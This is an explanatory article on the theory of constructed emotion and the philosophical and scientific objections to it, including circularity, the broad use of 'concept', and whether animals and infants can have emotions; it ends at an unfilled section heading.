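# Philosophical and scientific critiques of the theory of constructed emotion

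## What does the theory of constructed emotion claim?

The theory of constructed emotion is an account in psychology and neuroscience of what emotions are and how they arise. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University developed it with a large group of colleagues. According to the theory, the brain makes each episode of fear, anger or joy as it happens, using learned concepts to predict and interpret signals from the body and the world. Its main rival is basic emotion theory, a family of views on which some emotions are evolved responses, each with its own mechanism. Researchers who agree with Barrett that emotions arise from general-purpose mental ingredients, rather than from mechanisms specific to fear or anger, are called constructionists.

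Barrett set out to explain why people readily say that they are afraid or angry, and expect others to know what they mean, while scientists struggle to find the physical side of these states. She named this mismatch in the title of a 2006 paper, *Solving the Emotion Paradox*. In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* (2017), she writes that early researchers could not tie any single emotion to a consistent set of facial movements, bodily changes or neural circuits, and that brain imaging did no better a century later. Other specialists read the record less starkly. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2024), in *Introduction to Volume I* of a large handbook of emotion theory, reports that two physiologists of emotion, Bruce Friedman and Julian Thayer, concluded that every major theory has some support in the bodily data but none fits all of it.

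### One episode, step by step

In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida (2024) reverse much of the common-sense order of events in emotion. Suppose a woman walking home late sees a man standing still in a doorway. In the common-sense order, she sees him, judges him dangerous, and becomes afraid, and then the fear quickens her heart and moves her legs.

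Barrett told Nautilus that the brain sits in a "dark, silent box", the skull, and receives only effects, such as wavelengths of light, changes in air pressure and concentrations of chemicals. It has to infer the causes. The shape in the doorway could be a mugger, a neighbour hunting for keys or a coat on a hook. To narrow the possibilities, the woman's brain reassembles pieces of past episodes that resemble the present one, perhaps other walks at night or a parent's warning. The resemblance need not be visual, and the episodes may instead share a goal, such as avoiding harm. Barrett and Lida call the shared properties "features of equivalence" and say that in assembling them the brain builds a category for this one occasion.

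That category is a set of predictions, which begin in abstract form and gain detail as they spread. Some travel down through the brainstem to the spinal cord and prepare the organs and muscles. Others travel across the cortex towards the sensory areas and prepare the brain for what the woman should see, hear and feel if she moves. *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain* (Barrett and Miller, 2026) describes the anatomy behind these predictions. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass from many small, sparsely connected neurons to fewer, larger and more densely connected ones at the limbic edge of the cortex, losing detail on the way. Predictions run in the opposite direction. The limbic areas where they start also connect directly to the nuclei that control the internal organs, which is one reason Barrett and Miller treat regulating the body as the basis of categorisation. Much of the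 anatomical evidence comes from macaques and concerns how the cortex handles signals in general. It supports the account of how the brain predicts, but does not show that this process produces fear.

The brain regulates the body by anticipating its needs and preparing to meet them before they arise, a process called allostasis. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, gives the example of blood pressure, which the brain raises before a person stands up. On the dark street, the woman's heart speeds up before she takes a step because her brain predicts that she will run, and running takes energy.

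Signals then come back from her heart, lungs and gut, and the brain checks them against what it predicted. This sensing and modelling of the body's internal condition is called interoception. Signals from the street arrive at the same time. The brain may be making several predictions at once (run, cross the road, say good evening), and the incoming signals, weighted by attention, help to select among them. If the figure steps under a lamp and turns out to be a neighbour, the signals no longer match the prediction. This mismatch, called a prediction error, gives the brain an opportunity to revise its predictions and to learn. Her brain can draw on this experience the next time she passes that doorway.

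If the prediction stands, it has categorised the incoming signals and the actions under way. The quick pulse, the step into the road and the dread together make up an instance of fear. The fear is not triggered by a finished perception. Barrett and Lida hold that preparation for action gives rise to experience, so the woman feels afraid partly because her brain is already preparing her to run. Barrett's usual example, which she and Miller repeat in a joint interview in Nautilus, is a baseball batter, who would miss every ball if he waited to see it consciously before planning a swing. The example is a good argument that action cannot wait for conscious perception, but it does not show that the preparation has to involve an emotion concept, which is the more contested part of the theory.

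### Affect and emotion concepts

The woman's dread has a simpler component that psychologists call affect, which is how pleasant or unpleasant, and how aroused or calm, an experience feels. Constructionists explain its source in more than one way. Lindquist ties pleasantness to how well the brain's model fits its circumstances, so that uncertainty feels bad, and ties arousal to predicted bodily action and to the chemical signals involved in learning from error. In *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026) also trace pleasantness to a prediction that something will benefit or harm the person. All of them treat affect as necessary but not sufficient for emotion. A fever can make someone feel bad and agitated without feeling afraid. Barrett and Lida regard affect as a feature of every thought, memory and perception.

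According to the theory, such a state becomes fear through an emotion concept, a mental representation of an emotion category. Lindquist describes emotion concepts as clusters of predictions about how a kind of situation will unfold, what it will mean for the body and what to do about it. People learn them from experience and from one another, often with the help of a word. Her example is anger. In the United States, the concept centres on blocked goals and violated rights, and leads people to expect confrontation. In Japan, it centres on a breach of harmony between people, and leads them to expect a wish to mend the relationship. Anger is associated with bodily inflammation in the American studies she cites but not in the Japanese ones. She suggests that the brain raises inflammation where the concept leads it to expect a fight and possible injury. This is an interpretation of a correlation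 that other differences between the two countries might also explain.

The theory grew out of Barrett's conceptual act theory of 2006, which held that the mind turns feelings of affect into emotions by categorising them with concepts suited to the situation. Research on prediction and on the regulation of the body then led her to the present version, in which categorising begins before the feeling and affect is one of its products. Some constructionists still use the earlier description. West and colleagues (2026), for example, describe people as using conceptual knowledge to make sense of affective sensations, a description that Barrett and Lida had already abandoned. An objection to one version of the theory may therefore not apply to another.

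### Categories as populations

Fear is an emotion category, and the woman's fear in front of that doorway is an emotion instance, one episode in that category. Barrett and Lida blame much confusion on writers, including William James, who use "an emotion" for both.

Barrett and Miller define a category as a group of things similar enough to count as equivalent for some purpose. How something is categorized can depend almost entirely on that purpose. The same dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a garden and a flower in a bouquet. Barrett and Lida think emotion categories work like this. An angry person may scowl, cry, freeze or laugh, and may be trying to remove an obstacle, punish someone or look powerful. Instances of anger need not all share a physical feature or a single goal.

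The same signal can also belong to different categories. In *Context Reconsidered* (2022), Barrett prints a close-up of a woman who seems terrified. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. This one example shows that a face can mislead when seen out of context, but not how often that happens.

Barrett calls this way of seeing categories population thinking. She takes the term from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who used it for Darwin's view of a species as a collection of varied individuals with no ideal type. The average of such a collection may not match any of its members. For example, the average American household in 2020 had 2.53 people, a number no actual household can have. Barrett and Lida argue that there is likewise no standard fear, so fear of a bee sting, fear on a rollercoaster and fear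 of rejection by a lover are not imperfect copies of one. Instead, a person has a separate prototype of fear for each kind of situation in which they need one.

They draw the drastic conclusion from this that asking what makes all these episodes fear, and not some other emotion, has no meaning from a constructionist perspective. The comparison with Darwin helps them less here than elsewhere, because biologists who gave up ideal types can still say what makes organisms members of the same species, usually interbreeding or common descent. The closest equivalent in Barrett's theory is the act of categorising, and several of the philosophical objections start from that point.

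### Claims that can come apart

The theory joins together several claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next.

The theory's most modest claim is that emotions arise from ingredients the brain also uses for other things. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* (2021) lists four ingredients from Barrett's work: affect (under its older name, "core affect"), the use of concepts, attention, and putting emotions into words. Many psychologists could accept such a list and still think that a baby with no concept of fear can be afraid.

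Barrett denies that, because she also holds that concepts are necessary. She and Lida imagine a scientist watching a fly freeze, a rat run and a human gasp. The scientist sees fear in all three because a human brain can represent their common goal of protection from a threat. If the fly's and the rat's brains cannot represent that goal, Barrett and Lida say, the fear exists in the scientist's categorising and not in those animals. This claim has the largest consequences of any in the theory, since it bears on infants and most animals.

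The theory also claims that instances of one emotion category normally vary in brain activity, physiology, expression and behaviour. Barrett and Lida add that different sets of neurons may produce the same kind of instance, which biologists call degeneracy. Everyone in the dispute accepts that cases of fear vary, but they disagree about how much and why. Barrett attributes the variation to the brain fitting each response to its situation, while basic emotion theorists have tended to attribute it to context, people's efforts to control what they show, or measurement noise. Someone could accept all the variation Barrett describes and still believe in a fear mechanism with flexible outputs.

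Finally, the theory claims that emotion categories are part of social reality, as money is. Barrett and Lida call their position relational realism. They say that fear and anger are real, but that their reality consists in relations among signals in human brains, human bodies and the world, including other people. All human brains form categories by the same processes, but the emotion categories a person learns depend on their culture.

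Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a study finding that fear raises some people's heart rates and lowers others' would support the claim that emotions vary, but it wouldn't show that emotions require concepts. Likewise, critics may refute the claim about concepts without refuting the claim that emotions are made from general-purpose ingredients.

van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, proposed a different division of labour. They argued that basic emotion theory mostly addresses how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory mostly addresses what causes them. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, took the proposal to mean that one theory would explain bodily states and the other the feelings that follow, and they rejected it: the two theories rest on incommensurate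 assumptions, they wrote, and no one can reconcile them. A reply, *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025), maintained that the theories ask different questions and can complement each other. Barrett's group is right that the theory covers the racing heart on the dark street as much as the dread. It does not follow that every part of it conflicts with every part of its rival.

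### The "classical view"

Barrett calls the position she opposes "the classical view". She traces it to faculty psychology, the old doctrine that the mind consists of inborn abilities, each producing its own kind of state. Its modern proponents, according to Barrett, include Paul Ekman, who proposed an "affect program" for each basic emotion, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, the appraisal theorist Klaus Scherer and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs. She thinks they all make the mistake of essentialism, the belief that some hidden cause makes every instance of fear what it is. In their later chapter, Barrett and Lida call the view "typological" instead.

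Basic emotion theory fits the description best, though only loosely. West and colleagues outline it as the view that a small number of emotions evolved to meet recurring challenges, are universal across cultures, and have distinctive patterns of behaviour and physiology. The usual list is fear, disgust, anger, sadness and happiness, sometimes with surprise. Scarantino notes that the psychologist Michelle Shiota, in the same handbook, separates a caricature of basic emotion theory from the more nuanced version that Ekman developed over decades. Shiota also describes newer "discrete emotion" theories, which keep the evolutionary claim but allow much more physical variation.

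Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from, or consist in, evaluations of what a situation means for a person's well-being, including whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders a goal, who is responsible, and how much control the person has. These evaluations are not specific to any one emotion, so an appraisal theorist need not posit a dedicated fear circuit. Functionalists such as Adolphs identify an emotion by what causes it and what it does, and can allow its physical form to vary.

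Critics complain that the label lumps these positions together, so that evidence against one seems to count against all. Scarantino's handbook treats basic emotion theory and appraisal theory as separate research programmes, and in his summary of Barrett and Lida he describes only some appraisal theories as typological. Barrett and Lida partly agree. They exempt theories that use appraisals to describe an experience rather than explain its cause, and they acknowledge that recent appraisal research models variation. The label does identify a point of agreement, since most of these theorists expect the categories they study to exist whether or not anyone has a concept of them. But a failure to find a single facial expression for fear counts against a theory that predicts one. It counts much less against Adolphs's view, so Barrett needs a separate argument against him.

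Critics of the theory make these main objections:

- It is circular, because a person would seem to need experience of fear in order to learn the concept that makes fear possible.
- It uses the word "concept" so broadly that the word no longer explains much.
- Emotions are identifiable by what they do, however much their physical form varies.
- A theory that expects variation everywhere is hard to prove false.
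- Brain activity, faces and bodily responses sort into emotion categories better than Barrett allows.
- Variation, even a great deal of it, is compatible with emotion-specific mechanisms.
- A category with varied members can still be a natural kind, one that reflects real structure in the world and so supports explanation and prediction.
- Circuits deep in the brain, such as those Panksepp studied, produce emotions without concepts.
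- For all its talk of regulating the body, the theory neglects the living body and its surroundings.

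## Is it circular to say that emotion concepts create emotions?

According to the theory, nobody can be afraid without a concept of fear, and the brain builds that concept from past episodes of fear. This looks circular, but critics who say so may be making any of three complaints. Some ask how a child could get the concept in the first place. Some ask what makes an episode anger and not another emotion. Others ask how anyone could be wrong about what they feel. Barrett answers each complaint differently, and some of her answers work better than others.

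A feedback loop does not necessarily make an explanation viciously circular. Children get better at reading by reading, and as they get better they read more, but this process can start because a child can learn her letters before she can read. Constructionists describe similar feedback in emotion, in which a concept of fear shapes an episode and the brain then draws on that episode the next time it uses the concept. This would be viciously circular only if the first episode of fear required an earlier one, or if fear were defined only by reference to the word "fear".

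### How could a child learn the concept?

The acquisition objection goes as follows:

1. A child cannot be afraid until she has the concept of fear.
2. She can learn the concept of fear only by being afraid.
3. Therefore she can never learn the concept, and can never be afraid.

Children do become afraid, so at least one premise must be false. Majeed (2022), in *Does the Problem of Variability Justify Barrett's Emotion Revolution?*, credits a milder version of the objection to Scarantino, who made it in a chapter of *The Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2015), which Barrett edited with the psychologist James Russell. As Majeed reports it, Scarantino complained that Barrett had not explained how people acquire emotion concepts, and that she could not use the obvious explanation, that they acquire them by having emotions. This objection points to a gap in the theory but does not show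 that the gap can't be filled.

Russell, also a constructionist, avoids the problem by giving up the first premise. He agrees that people use concepts to group their feelings into emotions, but Majeed notes that Russell does not think they have to do so to have the experience. Barrett keeps the first premise and rejects the second.

In *Emotions Are Real* (2012), Barrett left the question of how such categories are learned to "another paper". By the time Majeed repeated the objection, Hoemann, Xu and Barrett had published a detailed answer, *Emotion Words, Emotion Concepts, and Emotional Development in Children* (2019). They propose that infants begin with affect and with patterns of sensation and movement, which their brains learn to predict. At three or four months, infants can tell pleasant from unpleasant if they both see and hear a person. They still have no way to group episodes that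 look and feel different until adults' words provide one.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with objects. In one, six-month-olds heard the same made-up word while looking at different dinosaurs. They then preferred to look at a fish, which suggests they had grouped the dinosaurs together. Infants who heard tones instead showed no such preference. In other experiments, infants saw an object that rattled when someone shook it. Those who heard a name for it, such as "blork", grouped it with other rattling objects even when the objects looked different. Those who heard no name did so only when the objects looked alike.

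Hoemann and colleagues think emotion words work the same way. When another child takes her toy, an infant cries and swats him. She also spits out her food, and stiffens when someone picks her up for bed. These episodes differ in almost every physical respect, but in each she is trying to remove an obstacle that someone else has created. Hearing the word "angry" on some of these occasions may help her brain treat them as alike.

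### A child told that she is afraid

We can try the same account on fear. Suppose a one-year-old girl has no concept of fear. A dog barks at her and she cries. A stranger leans over her and she clings to her father. The vacuum cleaner starts and she hides behind the sofa. An older boy backs her into a corner and she hits him. Each time, her father says, "You're scared."

On Barrett's theory, the girl is not afraid when the dog barks. She feels bad and agitated, her heart speeds up, and she hears her father's voice. Her brain can store all of this, including the sound of the word. Over the four episodes, it can learn what they have in common: something threatens her, and her distress ends when the threat goes away or her father protects her. Then a man in a mask comes to the door. Her brain draws on the earlier episodes, predicts a threat, and prepares her body to get behind her father. If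 the incoming signals fit this prediction, she is afraid for the first time.

The regress stops here, because her brain has made this fear out of four episodes of distress that were not fear. But Hoemann and colleagues describe an emotion concept as a set of predictions drawn from past emotional events, and on a strict reading the girl has had none. They therefore have to allow her brain to use episodes that only her father categorised as fear. The theory can accept this, and the second premise of the objection then fails.

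Whether children learn this way is less certain. Hoemann and colleagues acknowledge that no one has continuously recorded how caregivers talk to infants or measured the emotion words infants overhear. Young children use emotion words more if their mothers do, but talkative children may also prompt their mothers to use more of them. Researchers also don't know whether adults begin by naming emotions only in typical cases, such as crying at a dog, or also in puzzling ones, such as hitting.

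The answer also implies, counterintuitively, that anger does not exist for an infant who has not yet learned emotion categories, however loudly she screams. Barrett accepts this. The first strong evidence that children have distinct emotion concepts comes from two- and three-year-olds, who can match emotion words to posed faces, though Hoemann and colleagues think that the learning begins much earlier. *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?* (2022) argues more generally that constructionists who treat felt experience and everyday concepts as essential to emotion draw its boundary in the wrong place.

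In *Could Emotion Development Really Be the Acquisition of Emotion Concepts?* (2019), the philosophers D'Arms and Samuels point out that the proposal is unusual, since learning to walk or sing is not the same as learning the concept of walking or singing. They grant that it becomes less strange if an emotion concept is a network that itself produces the racing heart and the urge to hide. This requires a very broad sense of "concept", which critics also dispute.

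### What is the father naming?

The girl also cries when another child takes her toy, and her father doesn't call that fear. If his use of the word is to teach her anything, he must be responding to some difference between the episodes.

The rattle experiments suggest that the difference is already there. Rattling objects rattle whether or not anyone calls them blorks, and the name only helps infants to notice or expect it. If "scared" works in the same way, the girl's four episodes share something before her father speaks. Other experiments fit Barrett's view better. When researchers gradually changed one object into another, infants who heard one name formed one category, and infants who heard two names formed two. So a word can also help to draw a boundary where the objects have no sharp one, although the infants were still dividing up a real series of shapes.

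Barrett's group does not deny that infants have something to categorise. Hoemann and colleagues say the goal an infant must learn to recognise may be as simple as getting a hug or feeling safe with someone. They also describe an emotional event as an instance of affect linked to the situation and involving an intention to act. A girl who clings to her father because a stranger is leaning over her seems to meet that description before she has learned the word "fear", so a critic will say she is already afraid. Barrett can reply that the girl has only affect and a goal, and that her brain has not yet grouped this episode with others as fear.

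At this point, much of the disagreement is about what to call the girl's state, but how much the learning changes her is still a factual question. If the concept only lets her recognise a state she already had, her body should respond to the next dog much as before. Barrett expects the concept to change the response itself, including what her heart does.

Hoemann and colleagues also call emotion words necessary for mature emotion concepts, but later say that emotional development need not depend on them. The later claim makes it easier to explain how learning starts, since the girl could notice some of the similarities by herself. But the more similarities she can find without help, the less her father's word contributes to making her states instances of fear.

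### Does the comparison with money help?

The girl's father learned "scared" from his own parents, who learned it from theirs. Barrett's account of social reality is the natural place to look for the start of this chain. It uses the philosopher John Searle's rule that something (X) counts as having a certain status (Y) in a context (C). Her main example is a plant that can be a flower or a weed, but she also uses money. Paper, salt, shells and barley have all served as money, although nothing in their chemistry makes them money. People can buy things with them only as long as others agree to accept them.

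Barrett argues that bodily changes become emotions in the same way. A rise in blood pressure counts as feeling offended when the brain categorises it with knowledge about anger. Barrett says it can then do four things that blood pressure cannot do alone: give a bodily change a meaning in its situation, guide the next action, communicate with other people, and influence what they do. The people involved only need to share the category. They don't have to be aware of the agreement or agree about every case.

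The comparison with money answers a common misreading, that Barrett thinks emotions are imaginary, since a banknote really can buy bread. It is less helpful in explaining the first instances of an emotion. People could have begun to use barley as money without a concept of money, because barley was already worth having. They could accept more than they meant to eat, expecting someone else to want it, and the general practice could grow from there. A first use of "fear" could have grown in the same way, if people already noticed that some kinds of distress called for protection. This would stop the regress across generations. But the equivalent of barley's earlier value is a recognisable response to threat before there was any concept of fear, and critics would call that response fear.

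The comparison with money also suits some of Barrett's four functions better than others. Telling someone "I am angry" works only if the listener shares the category, just as a banknote works only if people agree on its value. But pulling away from a barking dog works without anyone's agreement, so money is a poor analogy for emotions that mainly serve to move the body.

One of Barrett's own examples suggests that emotions may not depend on emotion concepts. She argues that people can categorise their states without noticing, and borrows Searle's example of a recession, which can show in people's spending without their being aware of it. But a recession is a fall in economic activity, and it could happen in a country where nobody had the concept of a recession. If fear is more like a recession than like a banknote, people can have it without the concept of fear.

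### What makes an episode anger?

Even a complete history of how a child learned a category would leave a further question open. Suppose the girl's father had said "blork" each time instead of "scared". She could have learned just as well, so it remains to be said why her state at the door is fear. This is the individuation objection, here put in terms of anger:

1. An episode is anger because the brain categorises it as anger.
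2. The brain does this by reusing past episodes of anger.
3. Those past episodes were anger because the brain categorised them as anger.
4. Therefore the theory never says what distinguishes anger from any other emotion.

Barrett's group mostly answers by appealing to function. "Removing an obstruction that someone else has put in the way" describes a goal without using the word "anger", and "getting protection from a threat" does the same for fear. If all anger had the first goal and all fear had the second, the account would not be circular.

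The same researchers do not expect anger, or any other emotion, to have "a single, core function" (Hoemann, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Developing an Understanding of Emotion Categories*). Hoemann and colleagues say that anger can also serve to protect against a threat, repair a relationship, win a contest or gain insight into oneself. Protection against a threat is also the obvious goal of fear.

The girl who hit the older boy may have been protecting herself, or she may have been removing someone who stood in her way. Another parent might have said, "You're angry." Crying at the dog, clinging and hiding are easy to group as ways of getting protection, even without her father's word for them. The hitting could be grouped with them or with the episodes of anger, and her father's choice of word may be the only thing that determines which.

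This leaves Barrett with an awkward choice. If each emotion has a function that people can describe without naming the emotion, researchers such as Adolphs can identify the emotion by that function, without asking which concepts an animal or infant has. If an emotion has many functions, some of which it shares with other emotions, something other than function has to determine which instances belong to the category.

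The best candidate for what makes an episode anger is the history of the word. Hoemann and colleagues deny that an emotion is whatever an individual chooses to call it, because people learn their categories from a community. Barrett could therefore say that an episode is anger if the brain makes it with a concept that descends from the community's use of the word "anger". English surnames are similar. The Smiths have no trait in common, but each got the name from someone who already had it, and the earliest got it by working metal. Such an account is not circular, because the chain starts with something other than the word itself.

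But knowing someone's surname doesn't help much in predicting what they will do, and Barrett wants emotion categories to support such predictions. Shared customs might make these predictions possible within one culture, but different cultures have no shared word to rely on. Hoemann and colleagues say that Trobriand Islanders, who live off the coast of Papua New Guinea, treat a wide-eyed, gasping face as anger, while people elsewhere treat it as fear. To call the Trobriand category "anger", the researchers need a resemblance to English anger besides the word, and the one they give is that the face serves to warn off an enemy. This is hard to reconcile with Barrett and Lida's reply that it is meaningless to ask what makes all cases of an emotion the same, because anyone who translates an emotion word has to give at least a partial answer to that question.

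### Can people be wrong about their own emotions?

The last complaint concerns error:

1. If a person's brain categorises her state as anger, she is angry.
2. To be wrong about her emotion, she would have to be in a different state from the one her brain has categorised.
3. Therefore she can never be wrong about her emotion.
4. But people are sometimes wrong about their emotions.

Barrett accepts much of the third step. She describes a patient who tells his therapist about a great loss and categorises the event as anger, while the therapist categorises it as sadness. Barrett says that neither is more real, because no standard exists apart from the people judging. In her view, one can ask only whose interpretation better fits the norms of their culture.

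D'Arms and Samuels raise a puzzle about the first step, though they don't present it as a refutation of the theory. In her 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett wrote that someone who uses the concept of annoyance while attending to herself constructs an experience of annoyance, whereas someone who uses it while attending to another person constructs a perception of annoyance. But a woman who checks her mood and correctly judges that she is not angry is also using the concept of anger while attending to herself. D'Arms and Samuels observe that, on a simple reading of Barrett's statement, this judgement would make her angry. Likewise, a man who calmly remembers being annoyed last week would become annoyed again.

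The theory has a possible answer, since categorising requires both using a concept to predict and receiving signals that fit the prediction. Someone who considers whether she is angry may call up the concept without preparing her body for a fight, or may prepare and find that the signals do not fit. This would distinguish thinking about anger from being angry, although Hoemann and colleagues do not work out how the distinction applies to memories and denials.

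It would also allow for some kinds of error. Barrett describes categorisation as fast and unconscious, so a man may be angry while sincerely insisting that he is not. People can also be wrong about causes, because the concept is the brain's guess about what is producing its signals. A woman whose heart is pounding from coffee may attribute it to an upcoming interview. According to the theory, she really is anxious but is mistaken about why.

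The harder cases are those in which someone seems to discover what she felt. A woman may decide years later that what she took for concern about a friend was jealousy. Barrett can agree that she has discovered something true if her brain used the concept of jealousy at the time. Otherwise, she has only reinterpreted the episode. The theory offers researchers few ways to find out which concept her brain used. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes from the theory that researchers should give people's own reports priority over their faces and physiology, since neither reliably identifies an emotion, but in this case the woman's own report is in doubt.

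## Does the theory use the word "concept" too broadly?

D'Arms and Samuels point out that Barrett's account of learning becomes less strange if an emotion concept can raise the heart rate and move the legs. Most people would expect a concept to be something like an idea, which a person can have without these physical changes. Barrett's claim that nobody can be afraid without a concept of fear could be bold or nearly empty, depending on what she means by "concept".

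### What Barrett calls a concept

Sometimes an emotion concept is a folk concept with a name. In *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth takes constructionists to mean by "concept" a folk theory or script that people learn from their culture, about what fear is and how frightened people behave. English speakers have one for "fear" and could write down much of it.

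At other times a concept is a grouping by function, as when a dandelion in a garden counts as a weed, and it need not have a name. Barrett and Lida note that someone can sort apples into those for snacking, baking and target practice. English has no word for apples fit to throw, but a child can still pick them out.

Barrett also uses "concept" for something much briefer. *What is An Emotion?* (Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, 2019) is a dialogue between the emotion researchers Adolphs and Barrett, moderated by the physicist Leonard Mlodinow. In it, Barrett defines a concept as a representation of a category, and applies the word to the predictions and plans for action that a brain assembles for a single occasion. In later work, Barrett and Miller describe the category itself as an event of this kind, "something a brain does, not something a brain has". On their account, a woman who meets a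 cat builds one category if she is about to stroke it and another if she is about to swerve round it. She doesn't look up a stored idea of a cat in either case.

All of these may be present in one episode. The woman on the dark street has the English word "fear", groups this threat with other threats, and prepares to run. But she can also think about fear while calm, and an animal can prepare to run without having learned any culture's script. Barrett and Lida widen the meaning further by including "allostasis", "generalization" and "memory" among their lab's names for the process that gives signals meaning. They choose a name according to the aspect they want to stress, so the names need not be synonyms. Still, if using a concept can mean remembering, then "fear requires a concept" can mean "fear requires memory", which is a far weaker claim.

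### What people usually expect of a concept

Philosophers tend to require more of a concept. Many expect concepts to recombine, so that a girl who can think that she is scared and that her father is tired should also be able to think that her father is scared. Gareth Evans named this the generality constraint. She should also be able to use the concept when nothing is threatening her, for instance to decide at breakfast not to visit the house with the dog. And she should be able to apply it wrongly, for instance by thinking her father is scared when he is only out of breath. Psychologists have often required less, but according to Barrett and Miller they have usually expected a concept to be a stable structure, such as a prototype or a set of remembered examples, that the brain compares with what it perceives.

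Barrett's momentary concepts partly meet the philosophers' requirements. They draw on episodes from other times and places, so they are not mere reactions to whatever is present. They also share features such as "threat", which can be part of many different plans. But combining features into a plan is not the same as combining concepts into a thought, and it is unclear how a plan to run from this doorway could help the woman think about her brother's fear last year.

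Error is harder for the theory to explain. Suppose the woman's brain predicts that she will run, she does run, and the signals from her heart and legs match the prediction, but the man in the doorway was her neighbour. She was wrong about him, but was she wrong to be in a state of fear, or wrong that it was fear? A prediction error would indicate that some signal was unexpected, not that her brain had applied the concept of fear to something that was not fear. Barrett's 2019 definition left some room for this kind of mistake, because a representation can misrepresent the group it stands for. If the category is itself an event in the woman's brain, there is less for her brain to get wrong. Barrett can appeal to community norms, but these apply to the named folk concept, and most animals have no such norms.

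### The woman and the fruit fly

Barrett and Miller state that all animals categorise, and Barrett (2017), in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion*, remarks in passing that all living creatures do. If any brain that groups past events to guide its next action has concepts, then infants, rats and flies have them too, and the claim that emotions require concepts excludes almost no animal. If fear instead requires something like the concept an English speaker expresses with "fear", the claim implies that infants and most animals are never afraid, because they lack that concept. But evidence that brains predict and categorise supports only the broader sense of "concept". Critics may suspect Barrett of relying on the broader sense for her evidence and the narrower one for her conclusions.

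In the dialogue, Mlodinow gives the example of a person who sees a threatening figure on a dark street, walks faster, and keeps up the pace for several minutes after the encounter. A fruit fly that meets a threatening stimulus also walks faster and keeps it up after the threat has gone. Adolphs says that both are afraid, though the person's fear takes in more information and interacts with more of her mind. Barrett replies that neither exhibits fear, because observers infer it. She then says that both brains have constructed ad hoc concepts to plan and control the fast walking. The person can draw on threats that were nothing like a dark street, including some she has only read about, while the fly, as far as Barrett knows, may have to rely on physically similar episodes.

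Barrett's remark about inference applies equally to the woman and the fly, so it cannot distinguish them. They differ in how abstract their concepts are. This gives Barrett a reasonable answer to the dilemma. She can use "concept" broadly, for something every animal that plans its actions has, and keep "emotion concept" for a special kind that groups episodes by function across large physical differences.

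But abstraction comes in degrees, as Barrett acknowledges when she relates it to differences in brain architecture between species, and she does not say how much an emotion needs. At one point in the dialogue she requires little, saying that a brain that reuses past escapes from a predator is building a concept for evading a predator, "which we call 'fear'". A rat that had escaped a cat before could presumably do that. Later she says that an animal would need to make emotion concepts as a typical human does to experience emotions like a human. This is close to a truism, and it leaves open whether the rat has its own kind of fear.

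Barrett and Miller define abstraction more precisely, as a loss of detail. As signals cross the cortex, many different patterns of sight and sound end up as the same brief summary. An abstract feature such as "threat" is one such summary, and the fewer independent features it keeps, the more abstract it is. They also defend applying the language of categories to early stages of perception, because the brain's expectations affect visual signals from the start. By their estimate, about nine in ten of the connections in the primary visual cortex bring signals back from other parts of the cortex, and the same neuron can respond to different features as the context changes. On the traditional picture, by contrast, the brain categorises a cat only after detecting lines and edges and assembling them into the animal.

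This is good evidence that the brain does not categorise only as a last step. But a philosopher who reserves the word "concept" for what can enter into thought could accept all of the anatomy without calling those expectations concepts. Nor does the evidence show that abstraction is unique to humans, since the single-neuron recordings that Barrett and Miller cite, in which signals become more abstract and more relevant to behaviour, come from macaques. If a macaque's cortex can compute "threat", the macaque may have much of what Barrett requires for fear. Barrett and Miller suggest that words allow people to abstract further, but they do not show that fear depends on this further abstraction.

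### Would other animals have no emotions?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch assumes that the theory uses "concept" too broadly. In *Emotionless Animals?* (2024), he does not find the evidence for Barrett's theory compelling, but he thinks the theory could be true and that, if it is, emotions are probably unique to humans.

His argument depends on what the instances of an emotion have in common, not on animals' lack of language, since Barrett denies that emotion concepts require language. Things that people classify as red tend to affect the same receptors in the eye, which makes the concept of red easy to learn. Creatures with a "fear receptor" would find the concept of fear just as easy to learn, but according to Barrett, humans are not like that. A person may flee from a bear, hesitate before stepping on to a comedy stage, freeze at an email about a job application, or keep refreshing the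 news of a disaster that may involve a friend. These episodes share little that anyone could see or hear, and they involve different movements. On Birch's reading of the theory, people group them together because each is a response to a perceived threat that normally calls for vigilance or escape, where "normally" means what a community expects.

To learn such a concept, an animal would need to notice very abstract similarities and to belong to a group with social norms. Adults help human children by using the one word "fear" for all these cases. Barrett has written that chimpanzees can categorise abstractly but that, as far as anyone knows, "only we have the wiring to compute abstractions of this magnitude". If an emotion requires its concept, and only humans can form such concepts, then only humans have emotions.

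Birch may make the concept harder to acquire than it needs to be by including norms in it. The norms come from Barrett's comparison of emotions with money, but her example of evading a predator involves none. However, dropping the norms would bring Barrett's view closer to the thin reading.

One could instead argue that animals are cleverer than Barrett thinks. Birch mentions macaques and crows as candidates for abstract thought, along with bees, which can succeed at tasks that people solve by recognising sameness and difference. He does not expect this argument to work, because he doubts that even great apes grasp social norms in the way the theory requires. He also finds it implausible that an animal's capacity for emotion should depend on grasping social norms. Even if the argument succeeded, it would attribute emotions to only a few sophisticated species.

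Barrett's own solution is that the fear is real for the observer, though not necessarily for the animal, as she and Lida say of a scientist watching a fly and a rat. Birch tests this with the case of a mouse that startles in front of a laboratory camera. Years later, a scientist watches the film and categorises the mouse's state as fear. On Barrett's view, the mouse was afraid from the scientist's perspective, but would not have been if the scientist had never watched the film. Yet the mouse would have behaved and felt the same either way. Birch concludes that the scientist has ascribed an emotion to the mouse and has not given it one.

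Barrett could reply that social reality often works like this, since a shell can become money without changing at all. But a shell has no experience of being money, and people who ask whether a mouse is afraid usually want to know about the mouse's own state.

### Could fear be more like a smell?

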